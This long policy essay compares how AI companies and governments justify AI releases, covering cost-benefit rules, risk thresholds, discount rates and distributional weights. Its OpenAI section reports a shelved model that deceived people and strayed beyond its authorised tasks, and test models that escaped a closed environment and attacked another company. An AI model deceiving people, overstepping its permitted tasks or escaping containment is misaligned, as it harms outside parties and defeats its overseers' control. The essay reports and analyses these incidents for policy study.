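OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, "benefits all of humanity". Literally, this means that everyone benefits, but directors could also read it as requiring only a net benefit.

OpenAI's directors have a stronger legal duty to their company's mission than Anthropic's directors do. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business on several conditions. One is that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticizes the restructuring, considers this the most important concession the officials obtained, but complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

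Directors who ignore profits and consider only the mission still have most of the calculation left to do. One might think that every month of delay leads to deaths that AI could prevent, while another might think that haste risks human extinction.

OpenAI has a more specific rule for catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches a "high" level of capability in one of these areas, OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

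This is a threshold, so a model that could cure a disease is allowed no more risk than any other. It still involves some weighing. Read as an exchange rate, the definition of severe harm implies about $100 million per victim, nearly eight times the American value of a statistical life, although OpenAI offers it only as a definition. The word "sufficiently" leaves more room for weighing because it has no number attached. An executive who expects great benefits from a model may accept a smaller reduction in risk than one who doesn't.

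Altman's case for accepting some harm, which Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026) summarises, is an example of weighing, but he combines it with a limit by rejecting the most catastrophic risks. The two positions fit together if OpenAI first rules out any release whose risk of catastrophe is above a limit, then chooses the best of the rest:

$$\text{choose the } A \text{ with the highest } NB(A), \text{ provided that } P(\text{catastrophe} \mid A) \le t$$

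Here *t* is the highest acceptable risk. Altman's rejection of a 10 percent risk leaves open whether 1 percent would be acceptable. It also matters whether the limit applies to each release or to all of them together, since ten releases with independent risks of 1 percent carry a combined risk of almost 10 percent.

In November, Axios reported that Altman had also spoken in favor of keeping humans in charge of superintelligent AI, which is a view about who should decide, regardless of the total benefit.

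### Have OpenAI's limits stopped anything?

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Failing a standard was enough reason to shelve it, and OpenAI did not need to show that it would do more harm than good. The decision presumably cost the company money, so it is better evidence of restraint than a mission statement. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

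The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a safety committee that can stop releases. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, had earlier testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Requests for more information had also held up other models.

However, a limit on releases does not cover what happens before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The public could not use these models and so got no direct benefit from them, but the models still harmed another company.

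The Preparedness Framework was also supposed to cover dangers during development. But OpenAI had put off writing down safeguards for critical models until one was close, and Not For Private Gain argues that it then had to improvise them for Astra. OpenAI slowed its training in August and said it would update the framework. A threshold provides much less protection if a company decides which safeguards the threshold requires only after a model has reached it.

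### Google DeepMind leaves severity to society

Google DeepMind also relies mainly on thresholds. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company say advanced AI could raise living standards and speed up science, but they don't try to show that the benefits exceed the harms. They ask how to prevent severe harm, meaning harm great enough to matter to humanity as a whole. Human extinction clearly qualifies, but in less clear cases they say society should decide what counts as severe, based on the risks it is willing to tolerate.

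Google DeepMind's justification is more modest than Anthropic's claim to have passed a test on society's behalf. But society has no regular process for telling companies how much risk it will tolerate, and a company with a launch date will not wait for such a process. In practice, Google DeepMind sets the limits on risk itself.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. These levels cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must approve the safety case before the model's general release.

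Google's AI principles also require likely benefits to substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. The two rules are compatible if the company checks the threshold first and then weighs the benefits against the remaining risk. A model could then fail for being too dangerous or for being safe but not useful enough. But "acceptable" is no more precise than OpenAI's "sufficiently", and neither company has committed to a maximum probability of catastrophe.

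### The company as its own judge

| Company | Main argument for a release | Other arguments it uses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighing, in words | Mission, and comparison with rivals when industry-wide risk is high | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Threshold | Mission, and weighing in Altman's statements | Company leaders, though the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release |
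| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Weighing, in Google's AI principles | An internal review body |

All three leave the judgment to people inside the company or closely tied to it. Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic's conclusion that it passes the cost-benefit test, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this." He sees some merit in the company's list of benefits and does not accuse it of lying. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" may be so convinced they are doing good that they fail to ask the right questions.

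A slight bias in estimating the probability of catastrophe can make an expected net harm look like an expected net benefit. A limit on that probability gives some protection. If hopeful staff estimate a 12 percent risk at 8 percent, the release still fails a limit of 1 percent.

But bias can also affect whether staff think a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February rating for automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for its models. A company can also change the threshold. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. By July, it was whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. The new wording is more specific, but Mowshowitz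 considers it narrower, since a model might help such a team in other ways. He expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without having crossed it. That may be sensible in individual cases, but it makes the threshold depend on the company's judgment, which the threshold was meant to constrain.

Anthropic's main answer to concerns about self-interest is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees gain nothing from the company's profits. The trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must agree. Gadinis points out that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority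 of the board. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive but not the wish to be the people who build the most important technology in history.

Outside reviewers are another safeguard. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. No such rule applies to the chief executive, who makes the final determination. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They say that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and that its comments did not change their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Like METR's review of the February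 report, theirs covered a section on one kind of risk, so neither review tested the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

OpenAI can point to the mission-only duty and to the releases it has delayed. But when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people were expected to run the company and to stop it. The group also found no sign that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee safety.

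The companies can best reply by pointing to the embarrassing facts they publish. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and several training errors, and Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of the company because it had not been forced to reveal most of them. Such disclosures are good evidence that the reports are honest about particular risks, but weaker evidence about net benefit, because a company can describe every fault in its models accurately and still overestimate the good it does by building them. Anthropic could make that judgment easier to check by stating in advance how high a risk would have to be for its work to fail the test, but its February determination gave no such figure.

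## How do governments justify allowing, using or restricting AI?

Governments had written rules for weighing gains against losses long before AI companies did. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets them out for federal agencies proposing regulations in Circular A-4. In Britain, they are in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending and regulation. Officials would have to follow these rules to propose an AI safety regulation or, in Britain, to pay for a public data centre.

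Since 1993, American presidents have told agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. Agencies don't have to show this to leave AI unregulated. Outside a few fields such as medical devices, no American law requires a company to show that a model's benefits justify its costs before releasing it. The government therefore analyzes the costs and benefits of restricting AI much more often than those of AI itself.

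### What officials count

Under both handbooks, officials should express as many effects as they can in money. According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, this is generally possible for effects on wages and greenhouse gas emissions, but not for effects on national security. Officials can still calculate how much an unpriced effect would have to be worth for a proposal to break even. If a rule against AI-assisted cyberattacks cost £90 million and brought £60 million in measurable benefits, its contribution to national security would have to be worth £30 million. The Treasury also tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its measured benefits fall short of its costs, so the total alone does not determine the decision.

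| | Circular A-4, 2003 version | Circular A-4, 2023 version | Green Book, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Restored in 2025 | Withdrawn in 2025 | Current |
| Main discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2% | 3%, cut from 3.5% in autumn 2026 |
| Distributional weights | None, but a separate description of who gains and loses | Optional, with an inequality parameter of 1.4 | Parameter of 1.3, with unweighted figures alongside |
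| Whose welfare counts | US citizens and residents, with effects abroad reported separately | The same, plus effects abroad in some cases | UK residents |

The discount rate matters a lot for slow harms. Preventing $1 million of damage 50 years from now is worth about $34,000 today at 7 percent, $228,000 at 3 percent and $372,000 at 2 percent. The 2023 rate also fell gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The law firm Sidley predicted in its *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023) that the change would make stricter rules easier to justify.

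It had little time to do so, because on 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 one. In April, OMB's director withdrew the companion guidance on federal spending and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register (2025), also requires agencies to identify at least ten old regulations for elimination for each new one they issue. The aim is to cut what businesses spend on compliance, but net benefit also depends on the harm that regulations prevent. Suppose a new AI safety rule costs 100 units and prevents 150 units of harm, while the ten rules eliminated for it each cost 10 units and prevent 20 units of harm. Compliance costs would stay the same, but the new rule would prevent 50 fewer units of harm than the ten it replaced.

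### The running example by official rules

To weight a group's gains and losses, both the Green Book and the 2023 circular use the formula

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{\eta}$$

with *η* at 1.3 and 1.4 respectively. The median income in the running example is 40,000 dollars, so the thirty losers and the sixty small winners have a weight of 1. The ten richest earn five times as much, which reduces a dollar of their gains to 12 cents in the Green Book and 11 cents in the 2023 circular.

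| Rule | Total with official weights | Total if weights change as incomes do |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | +260,000 | +260,000 |
| Green Book, *η* = 1.3 | −178,000 | −248,000 |
| 2023 circular, *η* = 1.4 | −187,000 | −262,000 |

The official method gives each group a fixed weight, which is inaccurate when incomes change a lot. The last column corrects for this. With or without this correction, the system is a net harm under both handbooks, and the difference between 1.3 and 1.4 hardly matters.

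The withdrawal of the 2023 circular mattered. In 2024, an American agency could have reported a loss of 187,000 dollars. Under the 2003 version, it would report a gain of 260,000 dollars as its main figure and describe the losers elsewhere in the document. But Sidley points out that the 2023 circular only suggested the weights, so an agency could have reported the gain in 2024 as well. British officials who use weights have to show both figures. However, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent study for the Treasury, found that departments use weights inconsistently. It recommends a parameter of 1.25, which would make the loss 173,000 dollars.

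The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, welcomed the American weights for fixing what it called "a clear empirical flaw" in cost-benefit analysis, the failure to recognise that a dollar matters less to the rich (EPI). Another group, Equitable Growth (2023), criticised how agencies treat money that moves from one party to another. When the first Trump administration proposed restricting food aid in 2019, the official analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits as a "transfer" from the recipients to the government. By the same accounting, if an AI system wrongly stopped a poor family's payments, the family's loss and the government's saving would cancel out.

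*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* makes a good objection to the weights, arguing that weighting people's lives by income would protect them unequally. If what people will pay to avoid a risk of death rises in proportion to their income, someone on half the median income has half the usual value of a statistical life but, at an elasticity of 1.4, a weight of 2.64. Preventing that person's death would then count for 1.32 times as much as preventing a median earner's. Using one value for everyone avoids this result, but it amounts to assuming that the lower value and the higher weight cancel exactly, which the article disputes.

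A peer reviewer of the 2023 draft made a milder objection in *Advice on Guidance*, that a single weighted number can hide both the size of the gains and who receives them. Printing the two totals side by side, as Britain does, seems enough to answer this objection.

### Whose losses are in the total?

The Green Book counts only costs and benefits to people who live in the United Kingdom, with an exception for foreign aid. It leaves out visitors and people who might move there later. American practice has been less settled. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* explains that the 2023 circular described situations in which agencies could consider global effects, while the reviewer in *Advice on Guidance* wanted the main analysis to cover only effects within the United States.

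If the thirty people who lose out in the running example live abroad, the national total rises from 260,000 to 560,000 dollars. If the ten richest people live abroad instead, the total falls to −240,000 dollars. Three governments could therefore analyse the same system correctly and get three different totals, none of which measures net benefit to humanity.

When a government counts only harm to its own people, its estimates fall most for the largest risks. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and Britain less than 1 percent, so a British official who counted only British deaths from a threat to all of humanity would leave out more than 99 percent of the total. The expected loss can still be enormous. If each life is valued at 13 million dollars, a 1 percent chance of killing every American is an expected loss of about 44 trillion dollars, more than the country produces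 in a year. A government that cares only about its own people therefore has ample reason to worry about catastrophe, though less than if it counted everyone.

Restricting the total in this way is defensible, because a government taxes its own residents, answers to them, and may know little about the effects of its rules elsewhere. But this defence is stronger for a railway than for a technology that spreads everywhere.

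### Projects too big for the handbook

The Treasury tells officials not to count changes in gross domestic product when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy. It also sets a standard period of 10 years for assessing regulations. Both conventions are sensible for food labelling, but for transformative AI the first would leave out the main economic effect. The second would leave out the benefit of a rule that prevents a disaster in its twelfth year, unless officials agreed a longer period with the Treasury.

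The discount rate has a similar weakness, since it depends on a growth forecast that transformative AI could overturn. Freeman and Groom say that transformational projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself", and recommend analysing their effects on welfare directly instead of relying on a standard rate. A working group of British actuaries welcomed this recommendation in IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), but warned that practical, consistent methods for this are still hard to develop.

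Freeman and Groom also propose a lower discount rate, 1.5 percent, for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits come mainly when society is in trouble. Their examples are preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Research on how to contain a dangerous AI system seems to belong in this category. At 1.5 percent, £1 million of benefit from such research in 30 years would be worth £640,000 today, compared with £412,000 at the standard 3 percent.

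Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), and confirmed the 3 percent rate in the autumn Budget.

### A check on bias and lobbying

Economists can defend cost-benefit analysis without claiming that its totals are accurate. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it. After a frightening accident involving a robot, voters might demand an expensive rule that prevents very little, and overlook a dull fault in hospital software that kills more people. Requiring an estimate of how many deaths each rule would prevent makes that mistake less likely.

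Cost-benefit analysis can also help officials resist pressure from an industry. In 1982, the US Environmental Protection Agency considered relaxing its limits on lead in petrol, as some refiners wanted. Its economists then calculated that tighter limits would bring benefits worth several times their cost, mostly through lower blood pressure in adults, with smaller gains from cheaper vehicle maintenance and healthier children. In 1985, under President Reagan, who disliked regulation, the agency cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90 percent.

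Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that cost-benefit analysis gives more weight to effects that have a price. Companies can estimate the cost of complying with a rule, while the harm it prevents may be uncertain or hard to value. The imbalance would be severe for AI, because a developer knows what a delayed launch would cost, but nobody knows how much a month of testing reduces the risk of catastrophe.

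Governments can also choose the assumptions that suit them. An academic review supported Britain's cut in the discount rate, but the Treasury presented the cut as part of its plans to boost investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). In America, the 2023 circular was revoked after the other party won the White House. Susan Dudley, who had overseen regulation under George W. Bush, told E&E News that revoking it "was the right thing to do" (*Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*).

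Still, anyone can see that the parameter went from 1.4 to nothing and can redo the calculation with the old value, which outsiders can't do with Anthropic's cost-benefit test. The Treasury also makes officials raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates to correct for optimism, based on the errors in past forecasts. No AI company has published such a correction for its own forecasts.

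### Laws that set limits instead

The main AI laws in Europe and California don't require anyone to add up a system's total benefits and harms. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses outright, including social scoring that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the context in which the data was collected, and systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company can't defend a banned use by proving that it would do more good than harm. Legislators weighed benefits and harms when they wrote the list, so judges and companies don't have to do so in every case.

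One of the Act's bans allows some weighing of benefits against harms. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Before using it, they must consider both "the harm that would be caused if the system were not used" and the consequences for everyone's rights. This is the closest the Act comes to letting a benefit offset a grave intrusion.

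For "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the dangers until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not mention benefits, whereas European law on medical devices refers to "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". Elsewhere in the AI Act, the European Commission must consider "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit", among other criteria, before it adds a use to the high-risk list. Developers may still consider benefits when they decide what risk is acceptable under Article 9, because the Act does not define the word.

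The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a developer has to

1. set measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do
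2. decide which levels are acceptable, with a safety margin
3. compare the model with them
4. go ahead only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

These steps don't let a cure for cancer make up for an unacceptable risk of an epidemic. But the developer sets the levels of acceptable risk, so the Code has the same weakness as the companies' own frameworks.

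California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds determine what large developers must explain in a published safety framework, but they don't limit what a company may release. The law fines companies that break its disclosure rules. It doesn't weigh benefits against severe risks, because it doesn't forbid anyone to take such risks.

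The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm spread across many incidents. If a chatbot caused 1,000 deaths a year, one person at a time, it would never reach the threshold.

### AI inside government

A government that uses AI itself has to justify the choice differently, because the people affected often can't go elsewhere. In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to compare an AI system's expected benefits with its risks and not to use it "if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". This is a net-benefit test with a margin of safety, which makes it stricter than Anthropic's requirement that benefits exceed costs.

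OMB replaced that memo in April 2025 with one that puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They must also assess the likely effects before use, state the expected benefit, train the staff who oversee the system and give people a way to appeal.

Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive such safeguards after a written assessment. One permitted reason is that a safeguard "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". So an agency that pays disability benefits could in principle skip a test that would delay payments. Unlike the European rules for high-risk systems, the memos allow the value of continuing a service to justify accepting more risk. Each waiver covers only one system, and the agency must report it to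 OMB, which provides some protection. Neither memo covers national security systems, where mistakes may be most serious.

### For humanity or for the nation?

Leaders rarely cite any of these calculations when they explain their policies. In January 2025, Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By November 2026, Trump had softened a little. Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

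The British government has stressed economic growth. When it launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it said AI could bring the country gains averaging up to £47 billion a year over a decade. That figure leaves out any losses from AI. An official comparing options under the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, could not have counted such a gain in output as a benefit, though the Treasury does allow growth to feature in the broader case for a policy.

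Other governments more often say that AI should benefit everyone. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation to promote cooperation. India held an international AI summit in February 2026 with a Sanskrit motto meaning "welfare for all, happiness for all". These appeals also serve the interests of the countries that make them. China wants advanced chips that the United States will not sell it, and India wants a share of a technology that others control.

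Only one of Trump's three aims, human flourishing, is about humanity as a whole. The claim that American dominance promotes it assumes that the world will be better off if America leads than if China does. Many people outside America believe this, because a democratic government is easier to remove if it misuses its power. But while this belief supports staying ahead of China, it doesn't justify developing AI as fast as possible, and it leaves out the option of both countries slowing down together.

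Suppose that when a country speeds up AI development, it gains 10 units at its rival's expense and adds 4 units of expected loss to each country, because haste makes an accident more likely. The country's own net gain is 6 units, so an honest official counting only its people would recommend speeding up, even though the two countries together lose 8. If both speed up, each ends up 8 units worse off than if neither had. Better cost-benefit analysis would not prevent this as long as each government counts only its own people.

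### Acne treatment in Utah

A government unsure whether an AI system is a net benefit can sometimes find out through a limited pilot. On 5 October 2026, Utah began one in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and, for the next 400, reviews decisions after the AI has made them. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

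Starting small can be better than either a ban or an immediate release. For example, a prescribing system might be equally likely to bring 100 units of benefit across the state or to do 120 units of harm. Releasing it everywhere has an expected value of −10, so a regulator who had to decide today should refuse. If a pilot would show which kind of system it is, but reduce the total benefit by 5 units, the regulator could run the pilot and release the system only if it proved beneficial. The expected value would then be 0.5 × 100 − 5, or +45, compared with 0 for a ban.

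The Green Book calls this approach real options analysis and recommends it for projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse. How well it works depends on what a pilot can reveal. If Nolla's system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of one occurring would be only 10 percent in the first 100 patients and 39 percent in the first 500. Utah can accept that risk because a wrong acne cream seldom does lasting damage and the state can stop the pilot at any time. A regulator could not run the same pilot on a system that might escape its developer's control, because the first serious failure might be irreversible.

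## What could replace or limit the net benefit criterion?

Utah could start its acne pilot without working out the total costs and benefits of medical AI. For larger decisions, people need another way to proceed when they can't agree on the total. Most proposals keep the weighing of gains against losses but limit when it applies, what it may override or who does it.

### Rankings that survive disagreement

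People who disagree about weights and probabilities may still agree about some choices. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, worked out a range of positions between treating welfare as fully comparable across people and treating it as not comparable at all. Similarly, a government could extend the earlier test for a range of probabilities to disputed weights, and call one policy better than another only if its total is higher under every reasonable combination of weights and probabilities.

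Suppose the government is choosing among three policies for a new AI model. Open release would bring 100 units of gains and 20 units of harm from job losses. Staged release would bring 95 units of gains and 15 of harm from job losses, while limiting the model to research laboratories would bring 35 units of gains and no job losses. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Estimates of its probability under open release range from 1 to 10 percent. Staged release would halve that probability, and limiting the model to laboratories would reduce it to zero. People also disagree about whether a displaced worker's loss should count once or three times.

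| Policy | Losses count once, 1% risk | Losses count three times, 1% risk | Losses count once, 10% risk | Losses count three times, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 70 | 30 | −20 | −60 |
| Staged release | 75 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| Research use only | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Staged release has a higher total than open release in every column and at every weight and risk in between, so the government can rule out open release without settling either dispute. This rule does not rank research use against either of the other options. It would also prevent a company from calling open release a net benefit, because two of open release's four totals are negative.

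The table also shows why the government would do better to pay for tests of the risk under open release than to hold another debate about weights. Even if everyone agreed to count job losses once, staged release and research use would still be unranked. But if tests showed that the risk under open release was no more than 2 percent, staged release would be better at every weight.

Sen (2016, *Reason and Justice*) calls a gap of this kind tentative because more information could close it. Other gaps would remain however much anyone knew. He imagines a man, Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may find no sufficient reason to rank one loss above the other, yet be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria.

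Critics object that unranked principles will conflict in the cases where we most need guidance. Sen answers that many urgent cases don't need a complete ranking. For example, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society, but both wanted to abolish slavery. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) finds that even very weak assumptions about comparing people's welfare can narrow the options considerably. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) recommends partial rankings for climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

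The main difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable. Someone who gave job losses no weight and put the risk at 0.1 percent would prefer open release to staged release by 4.5 units. The government has to either justify excluding that view or accept that it can't rank any of the three policies.

### Limits on risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators rule out some risks regardless of the benefits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

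*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive chose its limits on risk. The regulator found that about 1 in 1,000 was the highest yearly risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and made that the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Below these limits, a plant must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each further precaution. Once the risk is below 1 in a million, the plant need not spend more on safety.

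Benefits and costs also influenced the limits. The Health and Safety Executive defines tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it "so as to secure certain benefits". An inquiry into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point suggested a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. The Executive adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

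Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to set a limit on risk: look at the risks people already accept, copy another industry's limit, or compare costs and benefits. Each is hard to apply to AI. People accept far more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones others impose on them. Copying another industry gives no clear answer because existing limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. To compare costs and benefits, maritime regulators used aviation companies' revenues to estimate how much benefit justifies one death, but an AI company's revenues may not reflect its contribution to science.

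A limit on risk still involves a trade-off, but regulators make it before they know which product the limit will block. That makes it harder for a company to accept a risk just because it has already built the model. The limit will also lead to some bad decisions when a risk is close to it. For example, a limit of 1 percent would block a model with a risk of 1.1 percent, even if the model were very valuable.

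British limits on individual risk would also be much too loose for a danger to everyone at once. A 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of human extinction means 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1 percent chance of extinction per century. Regulators usually set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

Some AI leaders expect a risk far above even the loose limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". He did not say that everyone would die, but if there were a 10 percent chance of everyone dying, spread over 20 years, each person's yearly risk would be about 50 times the British limit for the public.

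No major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rates it will accept from high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most proposed thresholds are qualitative or based on what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI safety practices often depart from established risk management.

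*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that companies adopt the same limits, which for misuse would be based on expected harm. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommended using limits on risk to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They also warned that companies could produce artificially low estimates, and suggested asking separate assessors about each stage of a possible attack so that no one assessor determines the result.

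A regulator also has to decide how many hazards to divide the risk into. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator allowed 30 in a million for each hazard but counted ten hazards instead of three, it would allow more than three times the total risk.

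### Must everyone benefit?

Another proposal is to require that AI benefit every person. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology.

1. **Human rights.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. When a technology is the best feasible way to meet basic needs and states fail to meet them, those who control it may have to help. This argument runs out once people's basic needs are met.
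2. **Beneficence.** People who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Advanced AI is expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the good that sharing it could do.
3. **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. Critics may say that sending money would be a better remedy. The reply is that rich countries are not sending enough.
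4. **Shared knowledge.** AI developers depend on centuries of science and on public education. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they passively receive, but AI companies actively exploit this knowledge for profit. Not everyone has clearly contributed to it, but since nobody can trace each contribution, the practical course is to include everyone.
5. **Global economic institutions.** Trade and property rules shape people's lives without their consent and often work against poor countries. Those who profit from these rules, or have the power to help, share a duty to correct the injustice.

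These arguments make a strong case against keeping the benefits for a few, and they still allow inventors to earn more than other people. But a person can benefit materially from a technology and still be worse off because of it. If one of the thirty losers in the running example received free AI services worth 500 dollars, she would still be 9,500 dollars worse off. A rule that everyone must end up better off would be much stricter, because it would require the winners to actually pay the 300,000 dollars of compensation that is only hypothetical in the compensation test.

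Risk makes "everyone" harder to interpret. If everyone has to end up better off, hardly any product with a billion users could pass, since it will almost certainly hurt somebody. If only everyone's prospects have to improve, a launch with a 10 percent chance of killing us all could pass if success would be good enough. This raises again the contractualists' dispute over whether to judge before or after the event. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention compensation for imposed risk as a possible further argument but don't develop it.

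In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. Under their "Risk Compensation Principle", governments should consider compensating people for being put at risk, especially when the harm would kill them and so make later compensation impossible.

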